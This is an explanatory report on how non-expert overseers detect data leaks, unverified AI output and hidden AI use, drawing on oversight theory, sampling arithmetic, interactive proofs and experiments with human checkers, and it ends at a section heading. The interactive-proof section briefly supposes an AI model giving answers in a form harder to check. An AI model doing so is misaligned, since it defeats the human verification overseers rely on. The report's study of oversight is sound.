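# How overseers detect violations they lack the expertise to recognize

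## Recognizing a violation and finding out about one

An overseer is a person or body accountable for work that others do, such as a manager, judge, regulator or company board. Many overseers lack the expertise to do or check that work, as when a hospital's board is accountable for surgery. Political scientists and accounting researchers have long asked how such overseers learn that somebody has broken a rule. Generative AI has made the question more pressing, because a person with little skill in a field can now hand in work that looks expert.

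In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on welfare compliance, for which it was paying the consulting firm Deloitte about $290,000. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment. The department had apparently missed these errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed a problem when he read in the report that a law professor at his university had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He alerted the press. Deloitte then agreed to a partial refund and supplied a corrected version, which disclosed that a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI, had helped to produce the report.

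The press coverage does not suggest that any data leaked. But if a consultant had pasted confidential welfare records into a public chatbot while drafting, the 237 pages would have read the same, and Rudge's expertise would not have helped him detect it.

### Three violations and the traces they leave

Confidential data leaks when someone moves it somewhere its owner has not allowed. The leak that matters most for AI happens when a worker types customer or financial information into a public AI tool. The finished work may show no trace of this. Any evidence would be in network logs, the tool provider's records or the memory of a colleague who saw the screen.

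Passing on AI output unverified means presenting it as fit for use without having checked it. The fault is the missing check, so passing on an entirely correct report can still be a violation, and a reader will find nothing wrong in the report. Errors are only a symptom of the missing check. A fabricated source is the easiest to catch because anyone can look it up in a library catalogue, and judges have encountered such sources in court filings. Most errors are harder to spot. A reader who does not understand the subject will not notice that a real paper fails to support the sentence citing it, or that a calculation rests on a bad assumption.

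Hidden use of AI means concealing the use of AI from someone who is entitled to know about it because a contract, a court rule or an employer's policy forbids the use or requires disclosure. Fluent text may carry no visible sign of where it came from. The invented references in the Deloitte report showed that AI had probably written some of the text and that nobody had checked it. If a junior consultant had looked up every reference and removed the false ones before delivery, the report would have been better, but the undisclosed use of AI would have been much harder to find.

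All three appear to be common. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, a summary of the same survey, reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 57% hide their use of AI and present its work as their own. These figures are based on admissions, so if they are wrong, they probably understate the conduct, though respondents will have interpreted "sensitive" and "hide" differently. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, helped fund the survey, and about a year later it had to withdraw one of its own reports because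 of mangled citations.

### Recognition and detection

Recognizing a violation means seeing from the work itself that someone has broken a rule, while detecting one means learning of it in any way, including from a stranger's phone call. Rudge recognized the fabrications. The department never did, but it detected them because he spoke up. He told Accounting Times that he had no doubt the works were fake "because I work in the area and I know my colleagues' work". A civil servant who read the same page just as carefully, but didn't know the people, would most likely have missed the fabrications.

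Careful reading is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, even among professionals. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to correct a flawed analysis plan and a flawed data analysis without AI help. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Both documents contained seeded defects, which are errors that researchers insert on purpose to measure how often checkers find them. More than half of the participants raised most of the defects that the text stated openly. For example, 70% objected to a step that dropped everyone who had not adopted the software under study. But none of the 20 caught a defect that required comparing a sentence with the number it described. The analysis reported correlations of about -0.005, which is effectively zero,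 followed by an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. The percentages may not generalize, because the sample was small and from a single company, and participants had only half an hour for both exercises. The missed defect still matters because unverified AI output is likely to contain claims that its own evidence does not support.

Political scientists encountered the difference between recognizing a violation and finding out about one long before AI. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which a legislature looks for misconduct in government agencies, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain. A legislature that relies on fire alarms need not understand an agency's work well enough to spot misconduct itself, but it does need someone outside who does, and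 a reason to believe them. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, described a field divided over how well legislatures can oversee agencies that have more expertise, with both sides assuming an answer that needs to be measured. Some scholars thought bureaucrats' greater expertise meant that delegating to them amounts to abdication, while others saw how much oversight legislatures conduct and assumed that it was enough.

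*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in detecting fraud than investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the groups one would expect to find it.

A detection channel is a route by which violations come to light. Eight of them matter for the three violations.

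| Channel | How a violation comes to light | What the channel depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Own inspection | The overseer reads the work and notices something wrong | The overseer's own skill |
| Expert audit | A qualified person examines the work, or a sample of it, for the overseer | A supply of experts and the money to pay them |
| Automated alert | Software flags a pattern, such as a customer file on its way to an outside website | A pattern that software can pick up |
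| Planted marker | A signal hidden in the material beforehand turns up where it should not | Someone who foresaw the misuse |
| Tip | A person whose job is not to look for violations reports a suspicion | A witness who knows and is willing to speak |
| Opponent's objection | A party with a stake in the outcome, such as the other side's lawyer, attacks the work | An opponent with access, skill and a motive |
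| Incident report | The responsible party or the victim reports what happened to a regulator or a public database | Someone who already knows, and a duty or a wish to report |
| Help from an AI model | A model examines the work and explains its doubts to the overseer | The overseer's ability to tell a good objection from a bad one |

Overseers have to recognize a violation unaided only when they inspect the work themselves. With the other channels, somebody or something else identifies the violation, and the overseer has to decide whether to believe the finding. That can be much easier. Judging whether a 237-page report is sound takes a specialist, but once someone has named a book that does not exist, confirming this takes a few minutes.

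A violation can also come to light through more than one channel. KPMG released a report on the use of AI agents in business in October 2025. It withdrew the report in 2026 after GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, analyzed the 45 citations, according to Sherman (2026) in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*. KPMG had not asked for the analysis, so the case was part automated check and part tip from an outsider. Fortune (2025) had already reported a second Deloitte case, in a million-dollar report for a government in Canada. The Irish Times reported on another large firm in July in *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026). *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) covered a November accusation over as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

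Outsiders were able to catch the fabricated sources in these cases because the documents were published, so any specialist or software company could check them. Outsiders can't check a consultant's report that stays inside the client's organization, and nobody knows how many such reports contain invented references. These cases therefore don't show that outsiders reliably catch fabricated sources.

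### Detection rate, detection share and false positives

People often confuse two measures that use a count of known cases. The detection rate is the fraction of all violations that are found. The detection share is the fraction of found violations that came through a given channel.

Suppose the staff of a large organization commit 1,000 violations in a year. Tips reveal 40, audits reveal another 10, and the other 950 go undetected. Tips then have a detection share of 80% (40 of the 50 detected violations) but a detection rate of 4% (40 of all 1,000). A manager who hears that "80% of violations come to light through tips" may think the hotline works well, although it misses 96% of violations.

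Shares also move when the channel itself has not changed. If the organization abolishes its audits, the share of tips rises to 100% while their detection rate stays at 4%. If it expands the audits until they find 160 violations, the share of tips falls to 20%, and again the hotline works exactly as well as before. The two measures are linked:

channel's detection rate = channel's detection share × detection rate of all channels together

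In the example, that is 80% × 5% = 4%. Records of known cases cannot supply the last term, because they leave out violations that nobody found.

The best-known figure on the subject comes from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners on 2,402 frauds that its members investigated. Tips brought 43% of these frauds to light, against 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. ACFE states that its data do not represent all fraud. Estimates for large US companies suggest that most corporate fraud goes undetected, so tips may reveal a much smaller share of all frauds. A 43% share means that tips reveal about 14% of all frauds if organizations find one in three, and about 4% if they find one in ten.

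A false positive is an alarm about work that contains no violation. False positives matter most when violations are rare relative to the volume of work. Suppose the 1,000 violations are all cases of hidden AI use, each in a different one of 50,000 documents, and the organization buys a detector that flags 90% of the documents with violations and 2% of the rest. The detector will flag 900 documents with violations and 980 without. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though its error rates seem good. An overseer who can't recognize hidden AI use from the text can't separate the two groups by rereading them, and has to find other evidence for each of the 1,880 documents.

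### What it means for a channel to scale

A channel scales if its detection rate holds and the resources it needs stay manageable as the volume of work and the expertise gap grow. The expertise gap is the difference in relevant skill between the overseer and the person or AI model that did the work. AI increases both the volume and the gap, since it lets people produce more work and take on work beyond their own competence.

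Volume and expertise do their damage in different places. For any channel that works by examining documents, the detection rate is the product of two fractions:

detection rate = fraction of violations in the work examined × fraction of those that the examiner recognizes

If the audits in the example cover a random 1,000 of the 50,000 documents, or 2%, the sample will contain about 20 of the 1,000 violations. The auditors recognize half of them, which gives the 10 detections and a detection rate of 1%. If the volume of work and the number of violations both grow tenfold while the audit staff stays the same, the auditors will still find about 10 violations, but out of 10,000, so the detection rate drops to 0.1%. Hiring ten times as many auditors would restore the 1% rate but cost ten times as much.

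If instead the volume stays the same but the work becomes harder to judge, so that the auditors recognize one violation in ten instead of half, they find 2 of the 1,000. Hiring more auditors of the same quality is an expensive remedy because they all overlook the same things. The organization needs better auditors, and in some fields it may not find any.

The main task in the experiment by Ma and colleagues partly illustrates both pressures. Before the checking exercises, the same 20 professionals had 30 minutes with an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The dataset did not record who had left. By default, the agent tended to invent a stand-in for "left the company" from certain columns and then "predict" it from those same columns, which yields a meaningless accuracy of 90% or more. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had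 one with this flaw (seven of the nine data science novices and four of the six experts), and none of the 11 noticed. The only two participants who noticed or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. Expertise therefore seems to have been close to necessary for catching the flaw, but most of the experts still missed it.

The participants who best understood their own analysis had finished 30% of the required work on average, against 76% for the others. Understanding took time that could have gone into output, so an employer who counts finished documents will tend to get documents that the people submitting them understand less well. An overseer who sees only the finished document has less information than these participants, who were checking work they had just commissioned from an agent themselves.

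This arithmetic applies only in part to tips, because the overseer doesn't have to examine anything until somebody raises a suspicion. If ten times as much work comes with ten times as many colleagues who see how it gets done, tips can stay at 4%. Gillespie and colleagues found that three in five employees had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, so colleagues often know about misuse, although knowing about it is very different from reporting it. Growth that comes from AI agents is harder to oversee through tips, because output rises tenfold while the same few people are there to notice violations.

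The detector from the earlier example also fails because it makes too many false accusations. At 500,000 documents, it still flags 90% of those that contain violations, but it falsely accuses 9,800 times a year, and someone has to investigate each accusation or decide to stop investigating them.

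## What theory says a non-expert can find out

An overseer who commissions expert work is in the position of a car owner collecting a repaired car. The owner can tell whether the car runs, but it is much harder to tell whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic actually fitted one. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services that buyers often can't judge even after using them. By contrast, buyers can judge clothes by inspecting them in the shop and wine by drinking a glass.

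*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways to cheat a non-expert buyer. Undertreatment means providing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment means providing more than the problem requires, and overcharging means billing for something the seller did not provide. A buyer's own knowledge seems to offer some protection. The paper cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

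A consultant who bills for a checked report but delivers unchecked AI output is overcharging if the report happens to be right, and undertreating if errors make it useless. Leaks and hidden AI use better fit a second definition of credence goods, in which buyers know what they want but cannot tell from experience afterwards whether they got it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna as examples.

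### Liability and verifiability

The theory has two remedies. Under liability, the seller has to solve the buyer's problem. This rules out undertreatment, but the seller can still do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one. Under verifiability, the buyer can confirm which service the seller provided, for example because the mechanic leaves the replaced part in the trunk. This rules out overcharging, but the buyer still doesn't know whether the car needed that service.

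With verifiability alone, the seller's honesty depends on the prices. Suppose a cheap repair costs the mechanic 2 and an expensive one costs 6. At prices of 6 and 10, the mechanic earns 4 on either repair and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. At prices of 6 and 8, the cheap repair earns 4 and the expensive one only 2, so a selfish mechanic always does the cheap one. A buyer who knows the costs can therefore tell from the price list whether to trust the diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that this knowledge is a very strong assumption, but even a rough version of the reasoning is useful to an overseer. A firm that earns the same fee whether or not it checks its report, and pays for the checking itself, earns more by skipping the check, just as the mechanic who charges 6 and 8 earns more by doing the cheap repair.

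The theory predicts that either remedy is enough if customers are alike and stay with the seller who made the diagnosis. Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds, with the same costs as in the mechanic example. Each buyer had a 50% chance of needing the expensive service, a sufficient service was worth 10 points, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. The table shows the results for markets in which buyers could neither choose among sellers nor recognize them from earlier rounds. Efficiency is the fraction of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

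| Rule in force | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, and verifiability had almost no effect. Sellers chose prices that made them neutral between the two services only about 4% of the time. The most common prices, 6 and 8, look fair because they would split the gains equally if the seller were honest, but they reward undertreatment. Even sellers with neutral prices often provided the wrong service. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 either way, while the buyer gains 6 from the cheap service and 2 from the expensive one. Some sellers provided the expensive service to buyers who didn't need it,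 apparently because they disliked earning less than their customers.

This is discouraging for overseers who rely on records of what was done. A log can prove that a consultant ran a particular check, but an overseer who doesn't know which checks the work needed learns little from it.

Liability succeeded in an experiment whose software prevented sellers from undertreating, but a real liability rule works only if somebody notices a bad outcome and proves it. Dulleck and colleagues point out that this can be impossible in medicine, where a court can't measure a patient's pain. A leak is even harder to notice and prove, since the work itself may be perfectly good.

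Reputation was a poor substitute for these two rules. When neither applied, letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds raised trade from 45% to 63% but left undertreatment about the same. The researchers suggest that a good reputation is worth less when cheating can go undetected. Competition lowered prices and increased trade without reducing cheating overall. Still, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds even when they were free to cheat.

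### Choosing which expert to believe

An overseer who can't judge the work can try to judge the people instead. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can be justified in believing one of two experts who disagree. He lists five sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, how many other experts agree with each, other experts' appraisals of them (including formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

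Agreement is only as good as its independence. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, which takes a novice who began at 50% to 80%. If a second expert of the same quality reaches the same view independently, the odds go up by another factor of four, and the novice should be about 94% confident. In general, the second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

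P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is true) ÷ P(second agrees | first agrees and the claim is false)

If the second expert only repeats the first, both probabilities are 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. Goldman shows that the same can hold without complete copying. An expert who follows the first only 40% of the time also adds nothing, as long as that rate is the same for true and false claims. Two reviewers who pass on the same AI model's answer to a question come close to this case. A second reviewer adds something only if they could catch a mistake that the first one missed.

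A shared interest among experts causes a similar problem. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice who knows who paid for a study can discount it. But if the same companies fund both experts, knowing this gives the novice reason to doubt both, but not to prefer either. Credentials don't help much if the people who award them have the same bias.

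Arguments are more useful to a novice when the experts are opponents, because experts with a common interest may never raise a damaging objection. A novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and can take this as a sign of greater expertise without understanding the objections. Research on debate between AI models builds on a similar hope. Goldman also warns against trusting quick, smooth answers, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give without knowing more. Anyone can produce smooth answers with generative AI.

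Track records are the best evidence a novice has, because whether a prediction comes true doesn't depend on the interests experts share. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something the novice doesn't. But many overseers never see such a test. A juror can't look up how often an expert witness was right in the past, and a consultant's clean record means little if nobody checked the earlier reports. *No Trespassing!*, a later reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic than he is about whether novices can reliably judge experts.

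### What a sample can reveal

An overseer can also have someone check a random sample of the work. Suppose a fraction q of all items contains a violation, and a checker who examines such an item recognizes the violation with probability r. A randomly drawn item then leads to a find with probability qr and to no find with probability 1 − qr. If the draws are independent, all n of them come up empty with probability (1 − qr)ⁿ. Therefore:

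chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

The table uses q = 2%, the rate in the earlier example of 1,000 violations among 50,000 documents.

| Probability of recognition (r) | Chance of a find in 100 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 165 |
| 50% | 63% | 299 |
| 10% | 18% | 1,497 |
| 1% | 2% | About 15,000 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

A sample can have a good chance of revealing at least one violation and still miss nearly all of them. With r = 90%, a sample of 100 documents reveals an average of 1.8 of the 1,000 violations, or 0.18%.

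A clean sample is harder to interpret. If r is 10%, the checker will report no violations 82% of the time, even though one document in 50 contains one. The overseer needs to know r to judge whether a clean report is evidence that violations are rare, and seeding defects is one way to measure it. Small tests leave r uncertain, though. When none of 20 people catches a defect, as happened once in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, r could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 14%.

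The formula also assumes that the checker's misses are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the checker understands the field and recognizes every violation, and a 90% chance that they don't and recognize none. The average r is still 10%, but the chance of finding a violation in 100 items is about 9% instead of 18%, and it can't exceed 10% even if the checker reads all 50,000 documents. Raising it further requires a different checker with different blind spots.

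### Deterrence

Checks can also prevent violations, if people expect to be worse off for committing them. In the simplest model, a rational violator compares the gain with the chance of detection times the penalty. Suppose that skipping the verification of an AI-written report saves a consultant $500, the penalty is $10,000, and the client audits 10% of reports. If the auditors recognize 90% of violations, the chance of detection is 9% and the expected penalty is $900, so a rational consultant would verify the report. If they recognize only 10%, the expected penalty falls to $100, and the consultant would skip verification. The client could then deter skipping only by auditing more than half of all reports or raising the penalty above $50,000. If the auditors couldn't recognize any violations, neither change would help.

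Deterrence depends on how likely violators think they are to be caught. An overseer with little expertise can deter people who overestimate that expertise, but only until they learn better, and the people doing the work are often well placed to know how little their overseer understands. In the laboratory markets with neither liability nor verifiability, undertreatment became more common over the 16 rounds. Dulleck and colleagues interpret this trend as a sign that some sellers learned to exploit their buyers.

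Violators can also adapt to what the auditors look for. A consultant who knows that the auditors look up references but never redo calculations has reason to fix the references and leave the calculations unchecked. For this consultant r is zero, even if the auditors' average r is reasonably high.

False accusations weaken deterrence too, because people who may be penalized anyway have less reason to comply. If auditors catch 10% of the violations they examine but also wrongly accuse 5% of the compliant consultants they examine, breaking the rule raises the risk of a penalty by five percentage points instead of ten, which halves the deterrent.

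### Checking work that one could not produce

A large expertise gap doesn't always mean a low r, because checking work can be much easier than producing it. Someone who could never arrange a large conference can still see that the schedule puts one speaker in two rooms at 10:15.

Mathematics offers a more striking case. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an expert claims that A × B = C. In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a shortcut for testing such a claim:

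1. Draw a random column t of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by t, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t and compare the two answers.

The answers always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if C contains even one wrong entry. One of the numbers in t multiplies the wrong entry, and changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so at most one of the two values can make the answers match. A wrong C therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, five checks take about 30 million additions and multiplications, while the schoolbook method takes about 2 billion.

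The sampling formula explains why this works. Let q now stand for the fraction of possible checks that would expose a false claim. If only one of the million entries of C is wrong and a checker recomputes entries at random, q is one in a million. With Freivalds's check, that one wrong entry affects the result of at least half the possible checks, so q is at least one half.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply interactive proofs to a person deciding whether to accept an AI model's claim. An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier", who asks for details and checks them. Here the AI model is the prover and the person is the verifier. The person first decides what risk of accepting a false claim is tolerable, say 5%. A false claim passes a single check with probability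 at most 1 − qr, where q is the chance that the check exposes a false claim when done correctly, and r is the chance that the person does it correctly. The person multiplies these bounds together as checks pass, accepts the claim once the product is 5% or less, and rejects it if any check fails.

How practical this is depends mostly on q. One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that two particular sessions don't overlap. If the schedule breaks only one, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. With r = 90%, the person needs 332 passed checks to reach 5%, so going through all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. Freivalds's check needs only six passes at the same r.

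The bounds can be multiplied even if the checks are not independent, as long as each check has at most its stated chance of passing a false claim, whatever happened in the earlier checks. The new proof uses this condition in place of the independence assumed in the researchers' 2025 version of the theory. The probability that a false claim passes every check is the probability that it passes the first, times the probability that it passes the second given that it passed the first, and so on. If each of these factors is at most its bound, their product is at most the product of the bounds.

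A fresh random draw can satisfy this condition for q, because the AI model can't predict what the person will check next. But the draws have to stay random. If the person makes a random check only one time in five and otherwise follows up on the model's answers, the schedule requires 1,663 passed checks instead of 332, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of exposing an error.

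Nothing comparable is available for r. Suppose a checker has a 10% chance of understanding the field and otherwise recognizes nothing. Each clean result lowers that chance, and after 100 clean items at q = 2% it is about 1.5%, so a bound that assumes r = 10% in every round is badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a success rate averaged over people or rounds doesn't establish the condition, and that a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes them harder to check. The theory no longer assumes independence, but it requires a guaranteed minimum of human reliability in every round, which may be just as hard to justify.

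Each extra check also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. With r = 90%, the person carries out all six of Freivalds's checks correctly only 53% of the time, so the method suits checks that people almost never get wrong.

Nobody has yet tested the procedure on people. The researchers ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another, but without prescribed checks or the acceptance rule, so the results show what unstructured questioning achieves. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It accepted 67% of the correct initial answers without a revision and 15% of the wrong ones, so its approval was informative. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was not useful evidence that an answer was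 correct.

Random checks with a known q also need a complete list of what must be true if the claim is true, and the person has to settle this list before the questioning starts. An overseer can write such a list for a report's references: each source must exist and must support the sentence that cites it. For leaks and hidden AI use, the overseer can't derive one from the finished work, which may show no trace of either.

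## Experiments with people who check work beyond their expertise

The value of a check depends on r, the probability that a checker who examines a flawed item recognizes the flaw. Researchers can measure r by seeding defects because, unlike readers of fraud records, they then know how many flaws there are to find. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the 20 professionals each had eight seeded defects to find, and together they caught 54 of a possible 160, or 34%.

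A catch rate can mislead on its own, since a checker who objects to every sentence will catch every defect. A good experiment therefore also includes sound work, so that researchers can count false alarms. Seeded defects imitate the errors that remain when somebody passes on AI output unverified, so they are relevant to only that one of the three violations.

### Flaws in the text and flaws in the evidence

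Ma and colleagues put their eight defects into an analysis of how employees had adopted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Five defects appeared in both the analysis plan and the finished notebook (a document that combines code, results and commentary), and three appeared only in the notebook. Participants edited the plan and then wrote a critique of the notebook. Their instructions were only to judge whether the AI agent's plan and output were good.

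| Seeded defect | Raised in plan (of 20) | Raised in notebook (of 20) | Raised in either (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops everyone who had not adopted Copilot | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Uses a single measure of adoption | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Shows managers correlations as a bar chart | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Treats a correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
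| Scales a chart so that negligible differences look large | Absent | 3 | 3 |
| Describes steps that the code does not carry out | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| Never states that the correlations are close to zero | Absent | 0 | 0 |

Participants made 51% of the possible catches on the first five defects, which a reader can find in the text itself. They made only 5% on the last three, which require comparing a claim or a chart with the code or numbers behind it. Nobody noticed that the notebook described a data-cleaning step missing from its code, although the group included five software engineers and five data scientists.

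Part of this gap comes from the design, because participants had two chances to raise the first five defects and only one to raise the others. In the notebook alone, the rates were 28% and 5%, which is still a wide gap, but it is based on only three hard defects and 20 people. With so few participants, a result of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Whether someone catches a defect also seems to depend partly on luck, since only three of the 14 people who objected to dropping the non-adopters did so in both documents, though some may have seen no need to repeat themselves.

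Earlier, 11 of the 20 participants had built the same circular prediction into their own models. Data scientists call this flaw label leakage, because the model's inputs reveal the label it is supposed to predict. A reader can also find this flaw only in the evidence, by tracing how the agent made the label.

The researchers had not planted this flaw, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to planted flaws. Two participants who completed every required part of the task had asked AI agents to critique the work or check it against the requirements, and neither learned of the leakage. The AI model that helped the researchers grade the notebooks sometimes missed it too. The task brief had stated that the dataset did not record departures, yet eight of the 20 participants could not say so afterwards.

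### When the automatic checks pass

Programmers can run their code, so they have a better chance than most readers of producing evidence of an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

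Participants easily identified the blatant defects. They resolved silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%).

The researchers traced where the other attempts failed. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of these, their checks were only generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. Participants targeted a risk specific to the task in 40 and produced evidence of the defect in 35. They recognized that evidence in 30 tasks and misread it in the other five.

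An overseer would have learned little about these tasks from a record that somebody ran a check or from the participant's confidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks that ended with an unresolved defect, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

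Nine of 12 participants resolved the billing defect, but only one of 12 resolved a scheduling defect that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects were chosen and can't be used to estimate the rate for silent defects in general.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of artificial errors by using mistakes that AI models had made. In the study, 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result. For a function that finds the items two lists have in common, one incorrect assertion rejected the right answer if a shared item appeared twice in the first list. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but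 only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

This experiment does show false alarms, since the programmers rejected 26% of the correct assertions. Although they knew the language and read carefully, their judgments would help only a little if one assertion in ten were wrong. An approval would lower the chance of an error from 10% to about 7%, and only about 17% of rejections would be justified.

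Plain-language explanations of the assertions did not improve performance overall. Poor explanations could lower accuracy compared with good ones. Programmers who read them were also more confident than those who read none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

### Omissions and assertions

Overseers who can't program may have only such an explanation to judge. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited 10 marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. Participants read descriptions of eight AI-written analyses of marketing data, without seeing the code, and listed any shortcomings. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants received $8, and the three best performers earned another $6.

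The participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They noticed wrong steps more often than missing ones. When the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, most participants raised no objection, although noticing this omission takes only basic knowledge of marketing. None named the variables the AI should have added to help predict sales.

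These flaws occurred naturally in real AI output, where Virk, Liu and the participants found them. This makes the material realistic, but the total number of flaws is unknown. The experiment can therefore show that people missed particular flaws, but it can't measure the true detection rate.

Omissions are harder to detect, plausibly because a reader has to think of the missing thing with nothing on the page to prompt them. When a statement is wrong, the reader can compare it with what they already know.

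The experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that a prompt helps people notice omissions. The analysis relied on one measure of adoption and ignored seniority, and 12 of the 20 participants raised each of these omissions. The participants had received a table of the relevant data columns, including those the analysis left out. A list of what complete work must contain may therefore help non-experts find some omissions they would otherwise miss, though someone with expertise still has to write the list.

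Layout may help people notice simple flaws. In one of Virk and Liu's tasks, the AI was supposed to optimize a price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of 10 participants noticed this when the explanation was in ordinary paragraphs. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation separated the steps, but only four of nine did when it also offered alternative methods for each step. The alternatives may have been too technical for readers to use. With groups this small, though, the differences could be due to chance.

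### How much expertise adds

In the programming tasks of Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and even advanced programmers only 57.1%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is in the expected direction.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI model's evaluations of teaching videos. They shifted some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a scale from 1 to 5, and 26 of these errors passed the researchers' screening. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored the 12 videos themselves on ten criteria, using the same scale. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons and stated how far they agreed.

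The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too high but only 40% of those that were too low. Their detection rate rose from 29% for two-point errors to only 55% for four-point errors, the largest possible on the scale.

These rates could be too high as a guide to expert checking, because the researchers excluded errors that nobody could recognize without knowledge from outside the video, which made the task easier. But some of the experts' misses may have been honest disagreements with the reference score, which would make the rates too low. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores.

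As with the detector of hidden AI use, even a modest false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. If one score in 50 were wrong, about 11 of every 12 objections from these experts would be to correct scores.

Expertise is also narrow. A video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI model flagged the error. A hospital board or court that hires an expert can have the same problem if the work falls outside that expert's specialty.

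### Checkers who expect errors

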